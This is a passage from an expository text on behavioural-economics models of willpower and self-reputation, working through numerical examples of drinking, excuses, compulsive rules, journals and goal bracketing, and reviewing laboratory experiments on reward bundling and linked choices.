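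| Initial confidence | What she does on the first weekend if free | Total payoff if free | Total payoff if kept sober on the first weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | drinks from the morning | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| 20% | tries; if weak, resists 25% of the time | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| 30% | tries; if weak, resists 43% of the time | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 40% | tries; if weak, resists 67% of the time | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| 60% | tries and always resists | 10.7 | 10.7 |

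Control helps the least confident, who would otherwise have drunk all day, and makes no difference to the most confident. It harms those in between, who would have had a good chance of restraining themselves and learning to trust themselves. At a confidence of 30 per cent, women do equally well on average with and without control, but the effect depends on whether they are weak or strong. A weak woman gains about 0.9 units from control, because it guarantees her one sober weekend. A strong woman loses 2 units, because she never discovers that she could have managed alone.

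After being controlled once, a woman with low or middling confidence will want to be controlled again, because she doesn't trust herself to try. Bénabou and Tirole describe this as dependence on external rewards and punishments. Expecting control in the future also weakens self-control now. If she knows that somebody will keep her sober next weekend whatever she does, her self-reputation will be no use to her then, so if she is weak she gives in today.

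This could be one reason why relapses are so common after enforced abstinence. A patient learns little from weeks in a clinic about how she will behave at home. As evidence, Bénabou and Tirole quote Ainslie's remark that children whose parents restrain them largely by pressure grow up to use fewer internal controls. But parents may be strictest with the children who control themselves least. A link between strict parents and impulsive adults would then appear even if external control had no effect on self-trust. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare people who came under external control by chance, not because of their own conduct.

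### Why she can't forgive herself

Under a trigger strategy, every later self would rather cancel the punishment, but in the self-reputation model the woman has no punishment to cancel. On the morning after a remembered lapse, she thinks her will is weak and trying is therefore worth 4. Drinking at once is worth 5, so she drinks. She could decide to forgive the lapse, but she knows that wouldn't make her any more likely to hold out in the afternoon.

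Bénabou and Tirole chose a model of learning for this reason, and because repeated games with known preferences have so many equilibria. Their model also works when the last weekend is known, whereas a trigger strategy would unravel. A lapse destroys information that the later self would have used, so it matters even if the game is about to end.

The two accounts also differ in what could repair the damage. A woman who has lost faith in her will could regain some by doing something hard that has nothing to do with drink, such as finishing a degree. Under a trigger strategy that depends only on her drinking, the degree would make no difference.

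Even in Bénabou and Tirole's model, though, the outcome depends partly on expectations. They get a single equilibrium partly by assuming that remembering a lapse never raises a person's confidence in her willpower and that a clean record never lowers it. Without that assumption, and with perfect memory, another equilibrium exists in which strong-willed and weak-willed people all give in, because each expects her later self to treat perseverance as a sign of weakness. It is hard to imagine anyone thinking like this, and Bénabou and Tirole point out that this equilibrium disappears if cravings vary enough from one occasion to the next. So the assumption seems harmless here, but the need for it shows that what a lapse means to someone depends partly on how she expects people with strong and weak wills to behave.

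### Good news as its own reward

The woman in Bénabou and Tirole's model wants to look strong because it will change what she does next week. Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, allow people to care for its own sake about what their choices reveal about them. In their model, a person weighs the ordinary utility of the outcome plus a diagnostic utility, which is the pleasure or pain of what the choice reveals about him. Their example is a man tempted by a casual sexual encounter, who can't tell how much of the temptation comes from a lasting inclination and how much from this particular partner. Suppose that each part is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and that the encounter has other drawbacks worth two-thirds. If he ignored what his choice revealed, he would indulge whenever the temptation exceeded two-thirds, or 78 per cent of the time. If he also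 wants to have a low inclination, and gives that wish the same weight as the outcome, he indulges only when the temptation exceeds 1, or half the time. Indulging would then raise his estimate of his inclination to two-thirds, and abstaining would lower it to one-third. When the temptation is exactly 1, that difference of a third equals the amount by which the temptation exceeds the other drawbacks, so he is indifferent between indulging and abstaining.

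People in both models allow for their own wish to look good, so they can't improve their self-image on average. Among the hundred women who started with a confidence of 0.3, sixty end the first weekend at 0.5 and forty at zero, so the average is still 0.3. Prelec and Bodner think such people are driven toward rules containing "always" or "never", and keep these rules mainly because they fear what a single lapse would reveal.

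The models make different predictions about the last weekend. Bénabou and Tirole's weak woman gives in then, because no later self is left to encourage. Prelec and Bodner's man might still abstain, because he would dislike what he learned about himself that same evening if he gave in. Their account also explains broken resolutions without hyperbolic discounting. Someone who resolves on Sunday to stay sober on Thursday gets good news about himself on Sunday but gives up nothing until Thursday, when the drink matters more to him. They admit that their account doesn't explain effort, since a man with a strong enough diagnostic motive does the right thing without any struggle. The motive can also work against his long-term interest, as when he refuses to join a dating service because joining would feel like admitting failure.

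### More weekends

Self-reputation has little effect when only one weekend is left to protect. In the example, a woman with no concern for her reputation would resist the first craving if her β were above 0.67. With that concern, she might resist if it were above 0.58. The endless threat in the earlier drinking example lowered the required β from 0.74 to 0.22. The payoffs in the two examples differ, but most of the contrast comes from the number of occasions at stake.

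Adding weekends would raise the stakes, but it would also give the woman a longer record to judge herself by. In the basic model the length of the record doesn't matter, because strong-willed women never give in. One remembered lapse therefore proves her will is weak. In reality, people with strong wills sometimes give in. Suppose strong-willed people gave in one time in ten and weak-willed people six times in ten. A woman who was 90 per cent sure her will was strong would still be 60 per cent sure after a lapse, and with the earlier payoffs she would go on trying. So the basic model exaggerates how much harm a single lapse does to someone with a good record.

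Prelec and Bodner noticed the same difficulty in their own theory. If people remembered all their earlier choices, a lifetime of evidence would eventually outweigh whatever they did today. Prelec and Bodner therefore assumed that people don't accumulate such evidence, noting that a lecturer who has just given a bad lecture tends to forget the good ones. They also knew of no evidence that people worry less about what their choices reveal about them as they get older. The assumption may well describe how people think, but giving too much weight to the latest lecture is a mistake, and both models otherwise assume that people draw correct conclusions from what they remember.

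### A will that changes

The basic model also treats willpower as fixed. Bénabou and Tirole relax this slightly in a footnote, where a weak woman may turn out to be strong on a later occasion. The change matters for projects where failing is worse than not trying, such as starting a firm that could go bankrupt. A woman who was certain to fail would have no reason to hide her weakness from her later selves, because she would not want them to try. If she might succeed next time, she may again want them to be confident enough to try.

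Practice could change willpower more thoroughly. In *Self-Control Cycles* (Ikeda and Ojima, 2025), resisting a temptation uses up willpower in the short run, but practising self-control gradually builds it up. When both this build-up and its effect on how hard self-control is are strong enough, consumption of the tempting good goes through cycles. A drinker might then alternate between sober and heavy periods even if her beliefs about herself don't change. The harm done by outside control would also depend on whether enforced sobriety counts as practice, which Bénabou and Tirole don't consider. If it does, a patient could leave the clinic with more willpower without knowing it.

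### Misreading one's own record

Bénabou and Tirole describe each temporal self as a rational judge of the evidence she has, although the person as a whole is inconsistent and may deceive herself. Bénabou and Henkel think this gives people too much credit. They report good evidence that people are at least partly naive about their self-deception. People who selectively remember flattering feedback end up with an inflated view of their ability, which wouldn't happen on average if they corrected for the bias.

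In the two-weekend example, this naivety helps. Suppose each woman treats a clean record as proof of a strong will. If she resists on the first weekend, she is then sure to try on the second. A weak woman would therefore lose 0.9 units by lapsing on the first weekend, so all seventy weak women resist. Everyone ends that weekend believing she is strong. The seventy are wrong and will give in the following afternoon, but trying and failing is still better than not trying. The average payoff over the two weekends is 10.1 units, compared with 8.7 for women who judge themselves correctly.

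In *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025), naivety has the opposite effect. The model has infinitely many periods. The person remembers what he did but not the passing circumstances that led him to do it, much as in Bénabou and Tirole's model. However, he never stops believing that his present bias is milder than it is. When he smokes more than he expected to, he therefore attributes it to something other than a weak will. He may conclude, for example, that smoking helps him concentrate or does him less harm than it does other people.

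Suppose, for example, that smoking on a given day will do 10 units of harm later, and that a man with a β of 0.6 smokes whenever he expects more than 6 units of pleasure. If he thinks his β is 0.9, he believes he smokes only when he expects more than 9. After a month of smoking nearly every day, he wrongly concludes that cigarettes nearly always give him more than 9 units of pleasure. Heidhues and colleagues show that when such a belief is relevant to how much to consume in every period, it makes him consume even more. By the standards of the patient person he thinks he is, he does worse than he would if he knew his true β.

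He may also come to predict his smoking very well, because the false belief about cigarettes accounts for it. His mistake appears when his circumstances change. He expects to quit once a stressful period at work ends, and then doesn't. A man who has failed at several diets can be just as confident about the next one. Heidhues and colleagues find some support for this in a study of experienced payday-loan borrowers, who predicted their borrowing fairly well but misjudged how they would respond to a new incentive to avoid it. This is hard to explain if the borrowers had learned how present-biased they were.

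*Misinterpreting Yourself* leaves out self-signalling, since the person in its model never chooses an act for what it will teach him later. But the model raises a difficulty for any theory in which people keep rules for fear of losing confidence in their willpower. Someone who can always attribute a lapse to the appeal of cigarettes risks little of that confidence by smoking one. After a lapse, Bénabou and Tirole's drinker thinks less of her willpower, whereas the smoker in *Misinterpreting Yourself* finds smoking more appealing than he had thought. Researchers could learn which reaction is more common by asking people, before and after they lapse, how strong their willpower is and how appealing they find the temptation.

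## Excuses, rigid rules and record-keeping in the self-reputation model

In the basic self-reputation model, resisting a craving is equally hard every time, so a remembered lapse can only mean a weak will. But people with strong wills also give in when they are ill, or when a host has made a special dessert. The second half of Bénabou and Tirole's model allows for this. On most days a craving is ordinarily hard to resist, but on some days, at random, it is harder. Without a reputation to protect, a strong-willed woman gives in only on the harder days, while a weak-willed woman always gives in.

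After a lapse, her later self has to judge whether her will was weak or the day was hard. She always remembers giving in, but she may not be able to tell whether the day was hard. Let ν be the probability that she later recognises an ordinary day as ordinary. Otherwise it looks hard in hindsight, as truly hard days always do. She can check every excuse if ν is 1, but if ν is 0, every lapse has an excuse she can't disprove.

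### Four ways to treat a hard day

The model allows four basic patterns of behaviour, plus mixtures in which one type resists only some of the time.

| Pattern | Strong will, ordinary day | Strong will, hard day | Weak will, ordinary day | Weak will, hard day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | resists | gives in | gives in | gives in |
| Flexible | resists | gives in | resists | gives in |
| Bright-line | resists | resists | resists | gives in |
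| Compulsive | resists | resists | gives in | gives in |

In the impulsive pattern, everyone acts as they would without a reputation to protect. The flexible pattern is often the best, because weak-willed people hold out on ordinary days and everyone accepts a hard day as a good reason to stop. Under a bright line, no excuse counts. Weak-willed people again hold out on ordinary days, but strong-willed people also hold out when giving in would be sensible. The compulsive pattern is equally rigid but doesn't restrain weak-willed people.

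A person can't just choose the pattern of behavior she likes best, because the pattern has to be an equilibrium. The available patterns depend on her confidence in her will, the strength of her cravings and how well she can check her excuses.

### A compulsive case

Consider the same two weekends as in the basic example, where drinking from the morning is worth 3 units, half a sober day 4 and a whole one 10, and a strong woman's β is 0.8. The weak woman's β is now 0.5. Resisting a craving causes 4 units of discomfort on 80 per cent of days and 6.5 on the rest. Holding out instead of giving up brings 10 − 4 = 6 more units later. On a hard day that is less than the 6.5 units of discomfort, so even someone with no present bias would give up.

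On the second weekend nobody has a reputation left to protect. A strong woman perseveres on ordinary days, when her craving weighs 4/0.8 = 5, and gives up on hard ones. Trying is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 to her. It is worth 4 to a weak woman, who always gives up. In the morning, drinking at once still counts for 5, so a woman who doesn't know her type tries only if her confidence that she is strong is at least 0.625.

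Suppose that a strong-willed woman has a hard day on the first weekend. Her craving weighs 6.5/0.8 = 8.1, which is 2.1 more than the 6 units she would gain by holding out. If her later self would take a lapse as proof of a weak will, she wouldn't try the following weekend and would get 3 units instead of 5.6. Discounted at 0.9, that loss is worth 2.3, which is just enough to outweigh the 2.1 and make her hold out.

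A weak woman on an ordinary day is 8 − 6 = 2 units short of wanting to hold out. She has only 0.9 × (4 − 3) = 0.9 units to lose by lapsing, because she would give up next weekend anyway. So she gives in, and she does so even more readily on a hard day. Only weak women lapse, so the later self was right to take a lapse as proof of weakness.

An observer who saw only the strong woman's hard day would conclude that she valued a later unit at at least 6.5/6 = 1.08 present units. She would seem to overvalue the future, although her actual β is 0.8. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that misers, workaholics and people with anorexia may be in her position. They quote the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues, who thought obsessions and compulsions might be attempts to compensate for a sense of having too little self-control.

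### Two meanings of the same lapse

So far the later self has been harsh. Could she be more forgiving? Suppose that she can check every excuse, that her confidence is 0.5, and that she expects strong and weak women alike to give in on hard days. A lapse on a hard day then tells her nothing, and her confidence stays at 0.5. But that is too low for her to try again. A strong woman would rather prove herself by holding out, and she can, because a weak woman would never do the same. To a weak woman the hard craving weighs 13, and she could gain at most 6.9 by resisting it. Below a confidence of 0.625, compulsion is therefore the only robust outcome. (Robust here means that it passes a standard test in game theory, under which nobody may attribute a surprising act to a type who could not possibly gain by it.)

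At a confidence of 0.7, both readings of a lapse can be self-fulfilling. If the later self expects strong women to give in on hard days, a lapse leaves her confidence at 0.7 and she tries again. The strong woman then has nothing to gain by holding out, so she gives in, as expected. If the later self expects strong women to hold out, a lapse proves weakness, so the strong woman has to hold out. Her willpower, the craving and the payoffs are the same in both cases.

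The forgiving equilibrium follows the impulsive row of the table, and both types prefer it to the harsh one. If a woman tries on the first weekend and we value the payoffs without present bias, the two weekends are worth 10.6 units to a strong woman under the forgiving reading and 10.5 under the harsh one. A weak woman gets 6.9 instead of 6.7 because her later self excuses her hard days too. The differences are small because only one day in five is hard.

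Bénabou and Tirole identify the better equilibrium wherever there are several, but they take no position on whether people reach it. They had preferred a model of learning partly because repeated games have so many equilibria, and it loses some of that advantage once excuses allow several equilibria here too. Still, it seems realistic that two people with similar habits can judge the same slip very differently. In the model, a therapist could free a patient from a compulsion without changing her willpower by convincing her that strong-willed people also rest when they are ill, but only if she already had enough confidence in herself.

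The harsh reading is also bad for people who do lapse. Baumeister and his colleagues thought that "Just Say No" campaigns against drugs or premarital sex often backfire, because even a minor breach can make a person's self-esteem and self-control collapse. Similarly, in the model, a weak woman doesn't even try the weekend after a lapse.

### When she can't check the excuse

Now suppose that every ordinary day looks hard in hindsight. The flexible pattern, in which everyone gives in only on hard days, is then no longer an equilibrium. Under that pattern, a lapse would be no evidence about a woman's will, so it wouldn't lower her confidence. A weak woman would therefore give in on ordinary days too, because she would later remember them as hard.

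To see how much self-control is lost, we need an example in which fear for her reputation can make a weak woman resist. Let her β be 0.6 again, and let the hard craving have a strength of 7, which even a strong woman with a reputation to protect can't resist. The table shows how often a weak woman then resists on an ordinary day.

| Initial confidence | If she can check excuses | If she can't |
|---|---|---|
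| 30% | 26% | 26% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 100% | 90% |
| 80% | 100% | 65% |
| 90% | 100% | never |

More confidence means more self-control when excuses can be checked, as in the basic model, but when they can't be checked, the most confident women behave worst. Of a hundred women with a confidence of 90 per cent, ninety are strong, and eighteen of those give in because they have a hard day. If all ten weak women also give in, eighteen of the twenty-eight who lapse are strong. That is 64 per cent, just above the 62.5 per cent confidence they need to try again, so a weak woman loses nothing by lapsing. At a confidence of 70 per cent, the same behaviour would mean that only fourteen of the forty-four who lapse are strong. That is 32 per cent, too low for them to try again, so most weak women resist. Bénabou and Tirole compare the later self to an employer, who accepts a story of hardship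 more readily from someone she trusts.

The flexible pattern can hold even when excuses can't be checked perfectly. In this example, it holds for women whose confidence is above 62.5 per cent, provided they recognise at least 74 per cent of ordinary days as having been ordinary.

Strong women react in the opposite way. In the compulsive example, with a weak β of 0.5 and a hard craving of 6.5, a woman with a confidence of 0.7 could forgive a lapse on a hard day when she could check excuses. When she can't, the same calculation as before shows that fourteen of the forty-four women who lapse are strong, so her confidence after a lapse would fall to 0.32 and she wouldn't try again. A strong woman must therefore resist even when her excuse is true, and compulsion is the only outcome left.

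Bénabou and Tirole, in *Technical Appendix for “Willpower and Personal Rules”*, give the exact condition. If x* is the confidence a woman needs in order to try again, a forgiving equilibrium requires her to start with more than

x*/(x* + (1 − x*)χ), where χ = (1 − π)/(1 − πν).

Here π is the share of ordinary days and χ is the chance that a day she remembers as hard really was hard. With the numbers of the compulsive example:

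| Ordinary days she recognises as ordinary | Chance that a day remembered as hard was hard | Confidence she needs to forgive a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 71% | 70% |
| 50% | 33% | 83% |
| 0% | 20% | 89% |

Easy excuses thus make weak-willed people laxer and strong-willed people more rigid. Bénabou and Tirole present this as a new, testable prediction. Testing it would require measuring willpower independently of the same behaviour, and nobody has an obviously good way to do that.

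Ainslie had also traced compulsiveness to a person's uncertainty about how she will later judge what she does now. He calls the assumption of imperfect memory a "roundabout route" to conclusions he had already drawn from hyperbolic discounting. The assumption does add something, though, because his own account doesn't predict who will become more rigid when excuses get easier.

One remedy is to settle the exceptions beforehand. In their slides, Bénabou and Tirole compare a personal rule to an incomplete contract. A precise rule leaves less room for excuses, but nobody can list every case in advance, and they see a bright line as a compromise between precision and simplicity. Some apps for changing habits limit the number of exceptions instead. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) mentions "cheat points", which permit temporary departures from a goal, and "streak freezes", which let a user skip a day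 without losing a streak. A user can easily check whether she has any left. But a limit that she can change herself does little to restrain her, and the same paper reports that users weakened their regimens over time while expecting to strengthen them again soon.

Bénabou and Tirole show how a person could also keep a rule never to look for excuses. Someone who really had a hard day could strengthen her case by going over the circumstances, but someone who is rationalising could gain even more by doing so. A person who remembers spending the evening on justifications may therefore conclude that she had no valid excuse.

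### Whether it would be better to forget

A woman whose excuses are unreliable might do better if she couldn't remember her lapses. In the compulsive example with a confidence of 0.7 and excuses she can't check, if she forgot every lapse, her confidence would stay at 0.7 whatever she did. She would give in on hard days without worrying and try again next weekend. The two weekends would be worth 10.6 units to a strong woman instead of 10.5, and 7.6 to a weak one instead of 6.7. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that someone with anorexia would typically be better off if she could forget about controlling her weight and accept being heavier than ideal.

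They say that forgetting is always better than compulsion if holding out on a hard day is a net loss. In the example, this doesn't hold when confidence is below 0.625. A woman who starts at 0.5 and forgets everything still has a confidence of 0.5 a week later, so she doesn't try. If she is strong, her two weekends are then worth 8.3 units, against 10.5 under compulsion. Holding out on a hard day loses her half a unit, but it also teaches her that she can trust herself. So forgetting helps a woman who is fairly confident and too harsh on herself, but it harms a strong woman who has little confidence and needs the proof.

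### Evidence of too much self-control

Someone who knows that her rules are too strict might want to commit herself to having fun. Kivetz and Simonson (2002), in *Self-Control for the Righteous*, looked for such people by asking travellers waiting at an airport which prize they would want if they won a lottery. A quarter chose a $70 massage or facial over $80 in cash, while only 9 per cent chose $70 of groceries over the same cash. But when choosing between the groceries and the massage or facial, 63 per cent took the groceries. People who chose the luxury typically explained that they would otherwise have spent the money on necessities.

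In a lottery with real prizes, 36 per cent of the women chose a spa treatment over a larger sum in cash when the draw was 14 weeks away, but only 18 per cent did when it was a week away. This is evidence against the objection that they were merely using the lottery as an excuse to indulge, since the massage should then have been most tempting when it was close. In three hypothetical versions, the effect of delay was too small to be statistically significant. *Repenting Hyperopia* adds that people increasingly regret having resisted temptation as time passes. These results are good evidence that some people think they indulge too little, but they don't show that the cause is fear of looking weak to oneself, since guilt or simple thrift would have the same effect.

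Psychiatric studies test more directly whether compulsive people only seem to overvalue the future. In the model, compulsive people are present-biased like everybody else, so they should show ordinary impatience about things their rules don't cover, such as money. The findings on anorexia are mixed. *Computational Perspectives on Cognition in Anorexia Nervosa*, a review, describes some studies in which patients who restrict their food discounted delayed money less than healthy people did, and one in which the difference disappeared once they had regained weight. Other studies found no difference. *Willing to wait* links symptoms of anorexia with lower discounting, whereas *Intact delay discounting but more optimal reward‐based decisions in anorexia nervosa* (Bernardoni, King and colleagues, 2026) reports normal discounting. Another review, *Delay discounting and anxiety*, describes lower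 discounting in people with obsessive-compulsive personality disorder, a condition marked by rigidity and perfectionism.

When people are also patient about money, the simplest explanation is that they really do care more about the future. Defenders of the model could reply that a very strict person might treat a question about money as one more test of her will. But if they can reply this way, almost no result from the discounting studies could count against the model.

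People may also abstain too much for reasons unrelated to reputation. Dong cites work by the economist Juan Carrillo in which a person is uncertain about how much she would like a drug, but not about her willpower. She avoids the drug altogether so that she won't find out, because she fears that her later selves would overindulge if they knew.

### Why anyone would keep an honest journal

In the basic model, a weak-willed woman is more careful when she expects to remember her lapses, so on Friday she might want to keep a journal. But the self who has to write the entry on Sunday night may have just given in to temptation and prefer to forget it. Bénabou and Tirole work out when she would still record her lapses honestly.

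In the basic example, every craving costs 4, the weak woman's β is 0.6 and her initial confidence is 0.3. In the evening she can write in her journal that she held out, write that she gave in, or leave the page blank. Leaving it blank takes no effort, a true entry takes a little, and a believable false one presumably takes more, because she has to invent a story and check that it is consistent. She may read the journal before the next weekend, and with probability λ something else reminds her of a lapse.

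In the model's equilibrium, a woman who held out records it, and one who gave in leaves the page blank. When she later finds a blank page, she knows she would have written something if she had held out, so the blank is as damaging as a confession. Nobody confesses, because that would only add the effort of writing. She may still be tempted to lie, but a lie helps only if nothing else reminds her of the lapse.

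Suppose that λ is 90 per cent, that she always reads the journal and that making a true entry lowers her payoff by 0.12 units. Without the journal, a weak woman resists the first craving 37 per cent of the time, and a woman who remembers no lapse tries again 82 per cent of the time. The journal raises these figures to 43 and 96 per cent. The two weekends are worth about 8.9 units with the journal and 8.7 without it, averaged over strong and weak women and valued without present bias. Buying the journal would be worthwhile if its price were less than the difference.

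By lying she could gain at most 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09 units next weekend. That is worth 0.054 units to her tonight, so she won't lie if a false entry would lose her more than that. But if something else reminded her of only half her lapses, she could gain up to 0.45 units by lying. A false entry would then have to lose her more than 0.27 units tonight to deter her, over twice what a true entry loses her. So a forgetful woman needs the journal more, but she also has more reason to lie in it.

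The journal is useful partly because writing in it takes effort. If true entries took no effort, the journal would work like a perfect memory. Women with a clean record would try again only 74 per cent of the time, and the average would fall back to 8.7. A weak woman who has to write an entry as well as resist the craving needs a better reward, which she gets in equilibrium because her later self is more likely to try again. But if the effort of an entry exceeded 0.14 units, she wouldn't think it worth the trouble even if she were certain to try again.

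Under stricter conditions, the model has a second equilibrium, in which the later self is more lenient and sometimes tries even when she finds no entry. Later selves can interpret a missing entry differently, just as they can a lapse on a hard day.

The woman in this example never records a failure, but some people do. Bénabou and Tirole's slides quote Charles Darwin, who immediately noted any fact that contradicted his results because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones. In the model, a person is willing to record bad news about herself when trying and failing is worse than not trying, because the record protects her from overconfidence. Darwin's habit is therefore better suited to deciding whether to publish a theory than to deciding whether to attempt a sober weekend.

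Bénabou and Tirole think that a resolution works like a mental journal. Someone who resolves to save $500 a month also resolves, at least implicitly, to check each month's bank statement to see whether she did. Each evening she can think honestly about her conduct, persuade herself that nothing happened, or avoid the subject. If she usually reflects on her good days, she will later notice the evening when she preferred not to reflect. On this account, people make vows in church or at New Year because they are more likely to remember a solemn occasion. Self-help groups and confession similarly make a drinker think about what he did, though they cannot stop him from drinking.

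This also suggests why people keep rent and food money in separate envelopes that they are free to open. The envelopes make it harder for them to overlook what they have spent. In studies by the marketing researcher Dilip Soman, people who paid by cheque, and so had to write down the amount, remembered their recent spending much better than people who paid by credit card. Writing down the amounts also made them less inclined to buy more. This supports the claim that records affect spending, but people may have just noticed that they had less money left, without drawing any conclusion about their willpower.

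### When a lapse spreads

If willpower is much the same whatever the temptation, a woman who gives in to a drink also learns something about whether she will stick to her savings plan. In their slides, Bénabou and Tirole compare this to firms that compete in several markets, where a price cut in one can start a price war in all. The more areas of her life depend on her belief in her willpower, the more she can lose from a single lapse.

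The compulsive example shows that this has both good and bad effects. Suppose a lapse would stop her from trying next weekend in one, two or three areas, each with the same payoffs. The table shows the strongest craving she would resist on the first weekend in each case.

| Areas at stake | Weak woman resists a craving of up to | Strong woman resists a craving of up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
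| 2 | 3.9 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 10.4 |

The ordinary craving has a strength of 4. With two areas at stake, a weak woman still gives in to it, while a strong woman may now resist a craving of 8.5 to gain 6 units. Fear for her reputation can restrain the weak woman on ordinary days only with three areas at stake, and by then the strong woman may resist cravings of more than 10 for the same 6 units. A broad resolution such as "I always finish what I start" therefore suits someone whose main problem is giving in, but is risky for someone who is already too strict.

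The alternative is to keep some areas separate, as Ainslie's drinker does when she gives up on parties to protect her rule at home. Bénabou and Tirole use his term, "lapse districts", for such areas. In their model, a woman who tells herself that she is hopeless about food in effect treats every day as a hard day for dieting, so giving in at dinner is little evidence of how she will do at work. Giving up on food makes sense if she cares much more about her work than her weight, or if concern for her self-reputation would not have made her keep the diet anyway.

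Koch and Nafziger (2016), in *Goals and bracketing under mental accounting*, give a reason for setting separate goals that doesn't involve self-reputation. In their theory, people set goals because falling short is painful. Someone who judges several tasks together is better protected against bad luck, since a good result in one can make up for a bad result in another. But she can also excuse slacking on one task by telling herself she will work harder on the next, and separate goals remove that excuse.

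*Motivational Goal Bracketing* reports an online experiment in which some people set a goal for each day's work and others set one goal for the week. Those with daily goals aimed higher in total and worked more. When the experimenters also enforced a minimum amount of work to get people started each day, average performance fell because many dropped out. The experiment covered a single task divided into days, so it supports setting narrow goals but doesn't show whether a lapse in one area, such as diet, weakens self-control in another, such as work.

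## Laboratory experiments: linked choices and inferences from one's own acts

The two parts of Ainslie's theory need different experiments. The first part is that people and animals choose more patiently between series of rewards than between single rewards. An experimenter can test this by letting one choice settle the whole series, which psychologists call linking. The second part is that people hold back because of what today's choice predicts about later ones. To test that, the experimenter has to leave every later choice open.

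### One choice, several rewards

Rats are useful for testing bundling because they presumably don't worry about their willpower. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, offered eight rats two levers. One delivered sugar water immediately, and the other delivered 150 microlitres of it after three seconds. Each press brought one delivery in half of the 72 sessions and three deliveries, six seconds apart, in the other half. In the three-delivery sessions, the rat couldn't choose again until all three had arrived.

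The immediate amount varied from 25 to 150 microlitres. Between 50 and 100, where preferences could go either way, the rats chose the delayed reward substantially more often when rewards came in threes. Hyperbolic discounting predicts a shift in this direction. A rat that found 75 microlitres now as good as 150 in three seconds should need about 90 now to find the options equally good when both came in threes. Each bundled press also delivered three times as much sugar water, but the rats stopped after about 55 rewards in both kinds of session.

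Reward size is a bigger problem in experiments with people, because they discount large sums less steeply than small ones. In earlier human experiments, a bundle of rewards was also worth more in total, so people might have been patient only because more money was at stake. *Choice bundling, unpacked* (Stein and Madden, 2021) removed this difference by asking 252 Americans online to choose between $500 now and $1,000 later, and then between the same totals split into three or nine instalments. The researchers adjusted the delay until the two options seemed about equally good.

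| Number of instalments | Delay people accepted | Delay a hyperbola predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 days | (starting point) |
| 3 | 443 days | about 407 days |
| 9 | 715 days | about 653 days |

The delay in the table is how much later each instalment of the $1,000 arrived than the matching instalment of the $500. The predictions come from adding up the hyperbolically discounted values of the instalments for someone who would wait 266 days for a single payment. An exponential discounter would accept the same delay in all three rows.

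The averages fit well, but individuals' delays often differed from the predicted ones by a factor of seven or more. The money was also hypothetical, and some nine-part schedules could have run for more than two centuries. Unrealistic length was much less of a problem in the three-part version, which still made people more patient. Stein and Madden regard the effect as unique to hyperbolic and closely related curves. However, a quasi-hyperbolic discounter who is patient about the long run would show it too, and their task gives only one number per condition, which is not enough to distinguish the curves.

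*Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (2022) reports a similar experiment with 302 people who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day. Some chose between hypothetical gains and others between hypothetical losses. Bundling made smokers value the larger, later gain more highly. It had a stronger effect on losses, making smokers more willing to accept a smaller loss now to avoid a larger one later. This could be useful in treatment, because the harm from smoking comes as a long series of losses.

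The measurements were rough, though. The researchers first estimated how long each smoker would have to wait for $900 to lose half its value, and used that delay in the main task. A single delayed $900 should therefore have been worth about $450, but the average value was still above $540 in every group. Nine instalments had no clearly greater effect than three.

All of these experiments let people or rats commit themselves to a series of rewards with one choice. The results support the valuation that Ainslie's argument starts from, but a drinker can't secure a month of sober evenings with a single choice.

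### When later choices stay free

In an experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe, Kirby and Guastello (2001) first used computerised auctions to find a pair of sums over which each participant's preference reversed. The participant preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one when both were ten days further away. Kirby and Guastello then offered each participant the first choice again, and said that it would come up four more times, at ten-day intervals.

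| What people learned about the four later choices | Share who switched to the larger, later sum |
|---|---|
| They could choose freely each time | 33% |
| They could choose freely, but today's choice was the best indication of how they would choose each time | 46% |
| Today's choice would settle all five | 84% |

When people had to take one series or the other, 84 per cent chose the patient one. Only a third of them chose patiently when they could also take the smaller sum today and plan to wait from next time on. Ainslie's theory predicts that some people will still choose patiently when they have this option, whereas O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive procrastinator would not.

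Part of the 33 per cent may be unrelated to the series. The experimenters had picked pairs of sums from which each person had just chosen the smaller, and people who answer such questions a little erratically will sometimes switch if asked again. It is also unclear how much the explicit statement about prediction added, since the difference between 33 and 46 per cent could easily be chance in a sample of this size. According to Stein and Madden, the suggestion had a statistically significant effect when the rewards were food but not when they were money.

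In *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of linking choices in a series on 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers, all students at the University of Cape Town. Each student made four choices, two weeks apart, between real sums of money. The experimenters told one group nothing about a series and told a second from the start to consider each choice as part of one. For a third group, the first choice determined the rest. Smokers became more patient when the experimenters suggested or imposed the series, and their patience grew with repetition. Non-smokers showed neither effect.

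The researchers had expected no effect on non-smokers, because they thought non-smokers already see such choices as part of a series. If the groups were the same size, though, each contained only ten smokers and ten non-smokers. An effect on non-smokers would have had to be large to show up, so not finding one is only weak evidence that there was none.

### A series as an excuse

Other experiments found the opposite. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, offered people a choice between something tempting and something more worthwhile. Some thought they were choosing only once, and others knew they would have the same choice again a week or a month later.

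| Tempting option and alternative | Took the tempting option when choosing once | Took it when the choice would recur |
|---|---|---|
| Light film or serious film | 57.5% | 80% |
| Light magazine or serious magazine | 53% | 83% |
| Large cookie or plain fat-free yogurt | 57% | 83% |
| Cookie or yogurt, with different students | 47.5% | 70% |
| 100 rupees now or 175 in two weeks | 37% | 64.5% |

Khan and Dhar argue that people feel less guilty about indulging now because they expect to choose well next time. In a separate experiment with the magazines, 67 per cent of one group predicted that they would pick a serious one the following week. In another group, which made no prediction, only 36 per cent actually picked one. Women who knew that the choice of snack would recur also expected to feel less guilt about eating the cookie, 3.2 on a seven-point scale instead of 4.6. These people were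 using the loophole in Ainslie's argument by planning to indulge today and wait on every later occasion.

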